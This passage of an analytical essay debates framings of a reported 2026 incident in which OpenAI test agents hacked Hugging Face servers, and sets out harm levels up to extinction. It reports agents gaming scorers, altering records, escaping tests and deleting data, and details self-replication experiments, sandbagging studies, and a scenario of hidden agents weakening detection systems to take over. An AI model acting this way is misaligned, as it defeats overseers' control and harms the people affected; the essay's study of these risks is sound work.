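Glyn Moody, who wrote the Techdirt article, finds these incidents worrying but calls "rogue" an anthropomorphism that obscures the important issues. The argument became heated after the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described OpenAI's agents as three successive "civilizations". The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) accuses Patel of telling a science-fiction story that distracts from the culpability of people at OpenAI. In Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, the economist Christian Catalini says the model did not want to escape, and that people should look instead at the race between laboratories, in which security slows a company down. The neuroscientist Anil Seth adds that such language could persuade people that the agents are conscious and deserve legal rights.

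Patel replied that he saw no value in avoiding words such as "intention" when describing behaviour that makes no sense without them. The software engineer Goedecke similarly argues in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that treating agents as human-like is a much better way to predict what they will do.

Patel and Goedecke are partly right about prediction. Saying that an agent was trying to fool the scorer summarises thousands of actions and suggests what it would do next. This doesn't require the agent to be conscious, just as a chess program doesn't have to be conscious for us to say it is trying to trap a queen. The word "civilization" adds much less. It suggests a shared history and purpose, and expecting either wouldn't help a defender work out where to look for stolen credentials.

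Describing an agent's goals doesn't excuse its maker, though Catalini is right about the incentives. A dog's owner is more to blame if the dog was known to bite, and the law currently treats software in much the same way. The lawyer Ilia Kolochenko, quoted by The Next Web, says that "AI did it" is no excuse and that the operator is likely to be liable. In Bostrom's version of the paperclip story, too, the disaster begins with a mistake by the programmers.

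The word "rogue" causes confusion mainly because people use it to mean different things. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, told Live Science that the models did not go rogue because they never developed an agenda of their own. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, accepts nearly all of Buckley's facts but considers the framing deeply misleading, because the paperclip maximizer doesn't develop its own agenda either. By Buckley's definition, a machine that killed everyone to make paperclips would not have gone rogue, so saying that an AI had not gone rogue would no longer reassure anybody. Samuel Hammond, an economist, reserves "rogue" for an AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to avoid human control. By that definition, the Hugging Face agents were not rogue, and Hammond calls cases like the attack misbehaviour. His definition is the most useful of these because an investigator can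 check whether an AI meets it.

### Extinction talk and present harms

Bode, in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, complains that stories about escaping AI play down the human failures behind each incident while warning of a *Terminator* future. The law professor Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, builds this complaint into an argument about regulation. She borrows the term "criti-hype" from the historian Lee Vinsel, who uses it for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so advertises the product it warns about. She says OpenAI described its own failure of control in a tone of awe, although it did not stage the attack.

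Klonick thinks this leads lawmakers to the wrong remedy. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to build ways to shut down, throttle or suspend their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. A kill switch is a remedy for a machine that is too powerful, but the bill would not have stopped OpenAI from misconfiguring a test or required an outside audit.

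Her criticism of the kill switch is sound. OpenAI could always turn its agents off, but for the week after the attack ended, it did not know that they had carried it out.

The wider claim, that fear of extinction crowds out present harms, has less support. As Klonick describes the bill, it would also require companies to report safety incidents, which is one of her proposals. Several people who take extinction seriously want much the same things she does. One of them, the blogger Scott Alexander, wrote approvingly of another bill that would require published safety cases, incident reports and audits. Attention is limited, and a hearing about superintelligence may displace one about leaked credentials. But Klonick only argues that this could happen and offers no measurement showing that it has.

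### Those who see the story borne out

Alexander makes the fullest case for the analogy in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. He concedes that the test was about hacking, that some safeguards were off, and that OpenAI may have botched the environment. But he argues that "it was only doing what it was told" is no defence, because the same was true of the paperclip maximizer.

He writes that critics had treated the story as obsolete for about five years, because language models imitated people and a model told to imitate a nice person would be nice. *AI 2027*, a forecast he helped write, called this a temporary reprieve. It predicted that companies would want agents that could finish long tasks and would train them on success at coding, hacking and games. This training would give the agents the goals of succeeding at the current task, repeating whatever had earned rewards before,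 and gaining generally useful abilities.

This account fits what is known of the attack better than Newport's does, and it was written first. But parts of it don't support the paperclip analogy. Alexander's example of a repeated habit is GPT-5.1, which silently opened a calculator and added 1 and 1 on about 5% of unrelated requests, apparently because training had rewarded calculator use. The model was not maximizing anything by doing these sums. The Hugging Face agents that risked their own scores for their peers may also have been acting on a trained habit. The resemblance to the paperclip machine depends on the first and third kinds of goal, and only the first is clear in the attack.

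Alexander also has some evidence that doesn't rely on written reasoning. In an earlier Anthropic test, Claude Mythos came across an answer key on a misconfigured machine. Anthropic used a tool to translate the model's internal activity into words, and the translation was about how the model could cover its tracks. This partly answers Newport's worry about invented reasoning, although the translation could be wrong. In another case, Mythos posted details of its break-out on public websites rather than hiding it, and Alexander admits he doesn't know how to interpret this.

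In a later post, Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he answers the economist Tyler Cowen, whom he takes to find the mildness of the first case reassuring. The first cloud of a hurricane may bring only light rain, Alexander says, and nobody concludes from it that hurricanes are harmless. A small calculation supports most of his reply. Suppose someone is evenly divided between a view on which 95% of such incidents will be mild and another on which only 70% will be. After one mild incident, the probability of the more comforting view is

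0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 58%

up from 50%. So Cowen's inference has some force, but one mild case is weak evidence about the severity of later ones.

The same post quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who shares many of Alexander's fears but worried that people concerned about AI would claim too much and look foolish later. He suspected that OpenAI had not given some of the models its usual alignment training. If so, the attack could not show that such training fails. Wijk and colleagues later found that neither model appeared to be a version trained to help with any request. That rules out only the most extreme form of his suspicion, so his warning still holds.

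In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Helen Toner (2026), who runs Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, says that AI developers had expected such an incident for years and still don't know how to prevent one. She doesn't mention paperclips, but she describes a strong tendency among agents to fulfil goals in unintended ways, sometimes even deleting data that was out of bounds or renaming files to mislead testers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives some support for this pattern, citing METR's list of 44 cases in which agents built by leading AI companies went against what their users wanted, escaped from tests or made up results. The list shows that the attack was not a freak event, but not how common such behaviour is, because there is no count of the runs in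 which nothing happened.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* mostly rebuts bad reasons for dismissing the attack. Its author, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, considers it ridiculous to call the attack a marketing stunt, since OpenAI lost control of its models and law enforcement became involved. Some people say the models merely copied hacker stories from their training data, and he replies that self-fulfilling science fiction should worry them more. He accepts that attributing intent to a model can absolve the people who built it, but insists that companies can be responsible for models they don't fully control. These replies refute the dismissals, but they don't establish that a more capable agent would go as far as the paperclip machine, and Platformer doesn't claim that they do.

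### The genie

In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Schneier and Raghavan prefer a much older comparison, the genie who grants a wish exactly as worded, to the wisher's regret. King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and could not list in advance everything he did not want turned to gold. They apply this comparison to the deletion of PocketOS's database, the Hugging Face attack and the gym booking, and say that in all three cases the agent completed its task in a way that went against its controllers' intentions.

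The genie analogy fits only the gym booking well, because it is the only clear case of specification gaming among the three incidents. The PocketOS agent did not fulfil its task even as worded. The ExploitGym agents broke both the wording and the spirit of their instructions, which required them to use the intended flaw.

Schneier and Raghavan also say that AI has not yet learned to grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible. The attack suggests a different problem, because many of the agents could state the context accurately and carried on regardless. One reader of the essay proposes telling an agent not to do anything that no reasonable person would want. That might help an agent that misunderstands its instructions, but it does much less for one that understands them and gives them too little weight.

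These objections don't undermine their proposed measure, the "genie coefficient", which would record how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant. Ordinary benchmarks measure whether an agent finishes a task but may not measure how. An agent that clears a backlog of insurance claims by denying them all would score perfectly on completion and terribly on the coefficient. Someone would still have to decide what the person meant, which is easy in that example but hard in many others.

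### The normal accident

The sociologist Charles Perrow published his theory of "normal accidents" in 1984, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some accidents are bound to happen in certain complex systems, even under flawless management, because the parts interact in ways that nobody foresees and a fault spreads before the operators can work out what is happening. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies the theory to the Hugging Face attack.

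The first half of the theory fits the incidents. Agents came to use a store for software packages as a message board because of a combination of conditions that few people would have predicted: thousands of agents were running at once, some had impossible tasks, training had taught them to collaborate, and strangers had left passwords online.

The second half fits badly, because OpenAI had weeks to act on earlier signs of trouble. If Khlaaf is right that basic precautions would have prevented the attack, it was not inevitable and so not a normal accident in Perrow's sense. PocketOS is a better example, because a token with excessive permissions, a mix-up between test and live systems, and backups stored with the original data combined to destroy everything at once.

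The theory also treats the parts of a system as able to fail but not to search for ways around an obstacle. A faulty valve does not look for another way through after an engineer closes it, whereas the agents tried thousands of ways. The paperclip story is more useful here because it leads people to expect that an agent will work around obstacles to its goal.

### What each comparison recommends

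| Comparison | Policy it favours |
|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer | Train agents to respect limits, keep the ability to shut them down, slow or ban work on superintelligence |
| Open door (Klonick) | Incident reports, outside audits, security standards for tests, liability for harm to third parties |
| Dog with a weedwhacker (Newport) | Stop running such agents unattended, with strict liability for those who do |
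| Genie (Schneier and Raghavan) | Measure how far agents stray from what people meant, and give the public a say in how companies use them |
| Normal accident (Perrow) | Redesign or abandon the technology |
| Normal accident (Foundation for American Innovation) | Accept some accidents and build the capacity to respond |

The last two rows show opposite lessons drawn from the same theory. Perrow wanted societies to consider giving up systems that could not be made safe. The Foundation for American Innovation answers that a society may reasonably decide that accidents cost less than rebuilding, and that it can learn from them. Its model is the response to the Morris worm, which led to the founding of the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT was officially announced five weeks after the worm, but it began with four part-time workers. When the Melissa virus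 struck in 1999, much of the world still had no equivalent, mainly because such teams depend on trust, which took years to build. The Foundation admits that two decades would be too long this time.

A response team would have been useful in July, when Hugging Face made the attack public four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. An established channel between laboratories might have shortened that gap. But relying on learning from accidents is reckless when nobody can undo the harm. The policy is reasonable only when people notice the accident and can recover from it, for example by restoring a wiped database from a backup stored elsewhere.

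Toner's proposals deal with an earlier stage. Governments have concentrated on testing models before release, but the Hugging Face agents ran inside OpenAI, and most of them used a model that the company never meant to release. She suggests running the usual safety tests every few months on a company's best model, released or not. Later, regulators could place their own examiners inside AI companies, as they do at major banks. Klonick also complains that most regulation ignores what companies do internally. Toner fears machines that can outmanoeuvre people, while Klonick calls AI companies ordinary firms that cut corners, but they agree that regulators should look inside the companies first.

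None of this would have saved the gym customer's place on the waiting list, because a private person was running that agent on his own machine. Limits in the booking software would have saved it.

The comparisons lead to a disagreement over whether companies should keep making agents more capable. ControlAI, a campaign group, sees the attack as a sign of what superintelligence would do and wants an international ban on developing superintelligence. Newport wants companies to work on other kinds of AI instead, and the Foundation warns that banning whole categories of experiment could hold back progress without making anyone safer. The attack alone can't settle the disagreement, because the case for a ban rests on abilities that the agents lacked in July 2026.

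## What separates serious harm from extinction

In July 2026, agents lacked several of the abilities they would need to cause human extinction, and they were much closer to gaining some than others. Dividing the range of harms, from a deleted database to the end of humanity, into levels helps show how far an agent would have to go.

| Level | Example | What an agent needs to get there |
|---|---|---|
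| Local loss | One company loses its database | Access and one bad command |
| Damage across many organisations | Copies of an agent wipe records at a thousand companies | Many copies or a shared system, and time before people stop it |
| Mass casualties | A blackout shuts hospitals for weeks | A way to act in the physical world, through machines or people |
| Permanent loss of human control | People are alive but can't stop or replace the machines that run their economy | Its own computing power, copies that people can't all remove, and victory over organised opposition |
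| Extinction | Nobody survives | A way to reach every group of survivors |

Society recovers from the first three levels, so large cases of them count as serious harm. Nobody can undo the last two.

### Degrees of losing control

Stix and colleagues sort failures by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the AI system and the damage it has set off). Their mildest class, *Deviation*, covers harm that people can easily contain and that costs less than about $1.4 billion, a limit they took from a 2011 US government risk assessment and adjusted for inflation. *Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that people can contain, though doing so may take great resources. *Strict loss of control* covers permanent harm of the greatest possible severity, such as human extinction.

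The limit for Deviation is high enough that Knight Capital's $460 million loss would have fallen below it if an AI agent had caused the loss. Stix and colleagues searched 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost. All 12 were above the limit. Four ended in extinction, and the other eight were bounded disasters, far larger than the incidents of 2026 but well short of extinction.

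Stix and colleagues' classification uses the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so their graph can't show an event that costs little but is hard to stop. For example, an agent could hide on a rented server for a year without damaging anything. This would cost almost nothing, yet it might be an important step towards a takeover. They do warn that losing control can be a "creeping problem", because nobody may notice it until the damage appears.

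Official definitions of "loss of control" also differ. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, which Stix and colleagues quote, uses the term only for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, the European wording covers the Hugging Face attack because the agents ignored their instructions, while the stricter definition excludes it because OpenAI could switch them off. California's claim that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times makes sense only under the broader definition.

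*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as people's ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, provided the goals wouldn't come about anyway. Applying this definition requires specifying who has lost control and at what level. For example, the *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five and the crew lost the ship. Passengers who got into lifeboats lost their belongings and missed their arrival date, but they kept control of their most important goal, staying alive.

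In July, OpenAI lost control of a test and Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers. Hugging Face's public models stayed intact, and humanity as a whole didn't lose control of anything important. The definition of loss of control is so broad that it can include a broken thermostat, so people can't judge how worried to be from the label alone. But the definition makes clear that people can lose control without any machine gaining it. If thousands of agents wrecked the payment system by accident, people might be unable to buy food even though no machine was in charge.

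### Running after discovery

If people stop an agent as soon as they notice it, it can usually do only limited damage, unless it works very fast. The agents of 2026 were mostly bad at staying active once people had found them. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions that targeted real people and organisations, and 17 of these came from Anthropic's model Mythos 5. AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

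OpenAI took far longer in July because it didn't know what its agents were doing. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and OpenAI failed mainly at sensing. As long as nobody notices an agent, it can keep operating without being able to resist attempts to stop it.

But staying hidden for long is harder than breaking in. Suppose defenders have a 1% chance each day of finding and removing a hidden agent. Its chance of lasting a year is then 0.99^365, or about 3%. Copies elsewhere would greatly improve its chances of surviving.

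### Computing power and copies

An AI agent runs on computers that somebody else owns and pays for. To become independent, it would have to rent or seize other computers and install a working copy of itself there, including its model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and the software that lets it act.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports 11 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself, such as buying computing power and passing the identity checks that banks require. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions and had no evidence that any model had spontaneously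 tried to copy itself.

The tests took place in a closed environment, with simulated payment companies and cloud providers where possible, and each covered only part of the process. If an agent had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI therefore treats failure on these tests as evidence that a model can't replicate itself, but doesn't treat success as proof that it can.

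Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the whole process at once in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told agents to break into a prepared server and install on it a language model that would answer questions. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4 succeeded 6% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded 81% of the time. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs and succeeded in 33% of the rest.

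In the runs behind the 81% figure, Claude installed a copy of Qwen, a model anyone can download, because it had no access to its own weights. Only the Qwen models copied themselves, and the best of them did so in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. In one trial, that model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave it a single instruction at the start and didn't intervene again.

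AISI found in 2025 that models struggled to install copies, and these results suggest that this has become much easier. But each of Air and colleagues' servers had one easily exploited flaw and no defences, and the agents knew where to find them. A server also needs powerful AI chips to run the copy, and Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers that have them.

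Whether the copies would spread depends on how many new ones each makes before people remove it. If a copy attacks n suitable servers in that time and succeeds with probability s, the average number of new copies is

R = n × s

Suppose each copy finds ten suitable servers. If it succeeds 5% of the time against real defences, R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is 0.5 and the copies die out. If it succeeds 33% of the time, as in the laboratory, R is 3.3 and the fifth generation has about 390 copies, provided there are enough servers. To end this growth, defenders would have to prevent about 70% of the new copies, by fixing flaws or removing copies sooner. Speed favours the agent, since each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion.

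Money is a smaller obstacle, at least for a small model. The Qwen model that most often copied itself runs on a single chip that rents for $1–2 an hour, or about $9,000–18,000 a year. The most successful models earned roughly that much in Andon Labs' simulated vending business. A leading model needs much more hardware, and an agent would first have to steal its weights from the company that guards them.

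Air and colleagues measured what agents can do when told to, so their results don't show whether agents would copy themselves for their own purposes. They cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half the models tried to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of servers. This doesn't contradict AISI's finding, because Zhang and colleagues put models in a situation where copying was useful. The July agents gained administrator access to a cluster at Hugging Face but never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers, and another copy would not obviously have helped them pass their test.

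### Physical action and organised opposition

An agent can cause mass casualties only if it affects the physical world, either through machines already connected to a network or through people who follow its advice. In one AISI study, people without a scientific background who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet. Writing a protocol is much easier than carrying it out, though, and AISI found that 2025 models still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish.

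An agent that wanted to outlive humanity would need an industry that runs without people, because its computers depend on power stations, chip factories and repair crews. Nothing in the incidents of 2026 comes close to that. A paperclip maximizer that killed everyone while people still ran the power stations would soon stop making paperclips, so it would have a reason to keep people alive until it had machines to replace them. An agent whose goal ended within days, and which didn't need electricity afterwards, would not have this reason for restraint. But it would also find it much harder to kill everybody in so little time.

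Of the requirements for causing extinction, overcoming organised opposition is the one we have the least evidence that agents could meet. In Air and colleagues' experiment, no one was defending the servers. The July agents faced a company that eventually locked them out, and they made no coordinated attempt to stop it. A takeover would provoke governments, armies and engineers, who could cut cables, shut down data centres and learn from every attack. No published test comes close to these conditions, so it is unknown whether agents would succeed, and a high score against an undefended server is only weak evidence that they would.

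### Cotra's warning

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the July attack, considers it a major warning and possibly the last clear one. Writing in a personal capacity in late August, she said the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, when a single agent might edit the tests it had to pass.

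The figure is her impression of how far the agents' behaviour had moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, not a probability. She thinks another jump of that size could lead agents to try very hard to maintain a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents that keeps running secretly inside the AI company. She expects leading agents to be capable of this within about six months, or by the end of February 2027.

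In her account, a takeover would come after that date, if it came at all, though some readers thought she was predicting one by then. The hidden agents would first recruit newer, more capable models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. Meanwhile, the company would hand over more of its work to AI, until the hidden group controlled how it developed new models. If governments and armies had also come to depend on those models by then, the agents could seize power.

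The strongest reason to doubt the 50% figure is that the remaining steps differ in kind from the ones already taken. The July agents faced people who weren't watching, but to keep power, agents would have to deal with people who respond to each move. They would also need control of physical things, which the July agents did not have. More agents and more ambition wouldn't supply these abilities, so it is misleading to describe agents as halfway to takeover.

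Cotra's scenario avoids part of this objection. Agents inside an AI company wouldn't have to rent servers, build power stations or fight anyone at first, because people would keep supplying computers and electricity for ordinary business reasons. Early on, the agents would mainly need to stay hidden for months. The requirements that look hardest would come last, when the agents were more capable and people depended on them more.

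The evidence for that is mixed. The July agents altered some records of their own work, but these were small, fairly obvious tests aimed at an automatic scorer. Cotra replies that the same methods changed records people might read, and that the agents could easily have tried to fool people if that had been their aim. Her team examined only 7 to 13 July, so it can't rule out more successful attempts afterwards.

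AISI looked for a related kind of deception, *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. Some models could do this when told to, sometimes well enough to fool automatic monitors. AISI then searched more than 2,700 transcripts from its own tests and found none in which a model wrote about planning to underperform. The search could have missed a model that planned to underperform without writing it down. These results also predate the July attack and the models involved in it, so they offer only limited reassurance.

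A hidden group also needs a reason to keep going. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and an agent has no reason to cheat once its test ends. Cotra notes that some of their projects outlasted the agents that began them because others carried on the work. A project could continue this way for as long as new agents arrived with similar tasks. A takeover lasting years would probably require a more general aim, such as the success of the group. The July agents helped one another to their own disadvantage, which may be an early sign of such an aim or only a habit from training in teamwork.

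Recent progress makes Cotra's forecast about capability more plausible. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models substantially exceeded that trend. Her warning that agents may soon be able to hide inside a company therefore deserves more confidence than her estimate of how far they have come towards taking over.

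### Control of infrastructure

An agent could kill many people without copying itself or defeating anyone if its owners had put it in charge of something that lives depend on. Stix and colleagues call the general condition a *state of vulnerability*, in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access to cause a disaster once something goes wrong. The trigger might be a badly chosen goal or a malfunction, so even perfect control over AI systems' goals would not remove the danger.

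Stix and colleagues discuss a scenario from Kalra and Boudreaux (2025) in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports. They class the scenario as bounded because people eventually take the affected systems offline and slowly recover. Companies appear to be becoming more dependent on AI, at least in finance. AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly listed finance connectors for AI agents and found that, between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new ones let agents take actions such as transferring assets.

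Such an accident would be worse if many operators relied on the same model and shared its faults. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies held 88% of the market for selling businesses direct access to language models in late 2025.

Such a disaster would be an instance of the paperclip argument only if the agent chose a harmful means because it served the goal. Suppose a water company tells an agent to reduce the number of alarms at its treatment plant, and the agent switches off the sensors. Contaminated water then reaches a city. The agent had no malice and switched off the sensors because that reduced the alarms. This clearly fits the story's first conclusion, that a harmless goal can lead to harmful means. If the agent instead misread a sensor and added the wrong dose of a chemical, the same number of people might die, but it would be an ordinary accident, more like the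 deletion of PocketOS's database.

Neither case leads towards extinction. Engineers can shut down the plant and bring in clean water. Silencing the alarms gives the agent little reason to seize anything else, unless it is a maximizer that keeps trying to make its success more certain. People gave the agent nearly all its power when they gave it control of the plant, so taking that control away would remove most of the danger.

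Human reactions could still turn a small failure into a much larger one. Chin and colleagues imagine that an AI system watching a tense border becomes unreliable, and the government sends in troops while engineers repair it. The neighbouring country takes this for aggression, and the two go to war. The deaths would then result from decisions by two governments, and the system's goal would hardly matter. This kind of disaster may be at least as likely as one an agent causes on purpose, but the paperclip argument doesn't explain it.

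### People who supply the plan

In the paperclip story, a single machine has great skill, plans far ahead and understands power. A person could instead supply the planning and the understanding of power, so that the machine needs only the skill. This possibility is sometimes called catastrophe without agency, although the person still has agency.

An AI system could run factories and computer networks better than any human without planning beyond its current task. An owner who wanted power could make the strategic decisions, such as where to expand, and hide the operation from the authorities. This system would have to do much less on its own than Bostrom's machine, so the danger could arrive sooner. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a small-scale example. People spent years planning the attack, and the worm carried it out with no strategy of its own.

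Air and colleagues' results fit a person deliberately releasing a self-copying agent better than they fit agents escaping on their own. The researchers instructed the agent to spread and, at each step, gave it the address of one vulnerable server. Someone who wanted to release such an agent could do the same. The researchers also point out that people can remove the safety training from models they have downloaded.

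Dividing the abilities between a person and a machine matters in practice, despite the objection that the two together still have everything the original argument requires. The threat of prison may deter a person, police can investigate them, and conspirators leave messages. One person can also direct only so many systems at once, a limit that doesn't apply to agents that plan for themselves.

The owner's goal of gaining power is neither trivial nor harmless, so this scenario still isn't the paperclip argument. It is closer to the old danger of a tyrant with a new weapon. Extinction is also less likely, since a tyrant usually wants to survive and have people to rule. But the loss could be permanent. In Chin and colleagues' terms, nearly everyone would have lost control of their most important goals, while one person would have kept that control and the machine would never have had any.

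The answer changes if the owner only wants to sell paperclips. Suppose the agent proposes buying a rival's supplier, then skipping a safety inspection, then moving production to a place with weaker laws. The owner approves each step because sales go up, without thinking much about where the steps lead. The goal is trivial and nobody is malicious, but the harm grows because harmful means help achieve it. This is an instance of the first conclusion, with the owner supplying the authority the agent lacks. As long as the agent needs that authority, the owner can stop it by refusing the next request.
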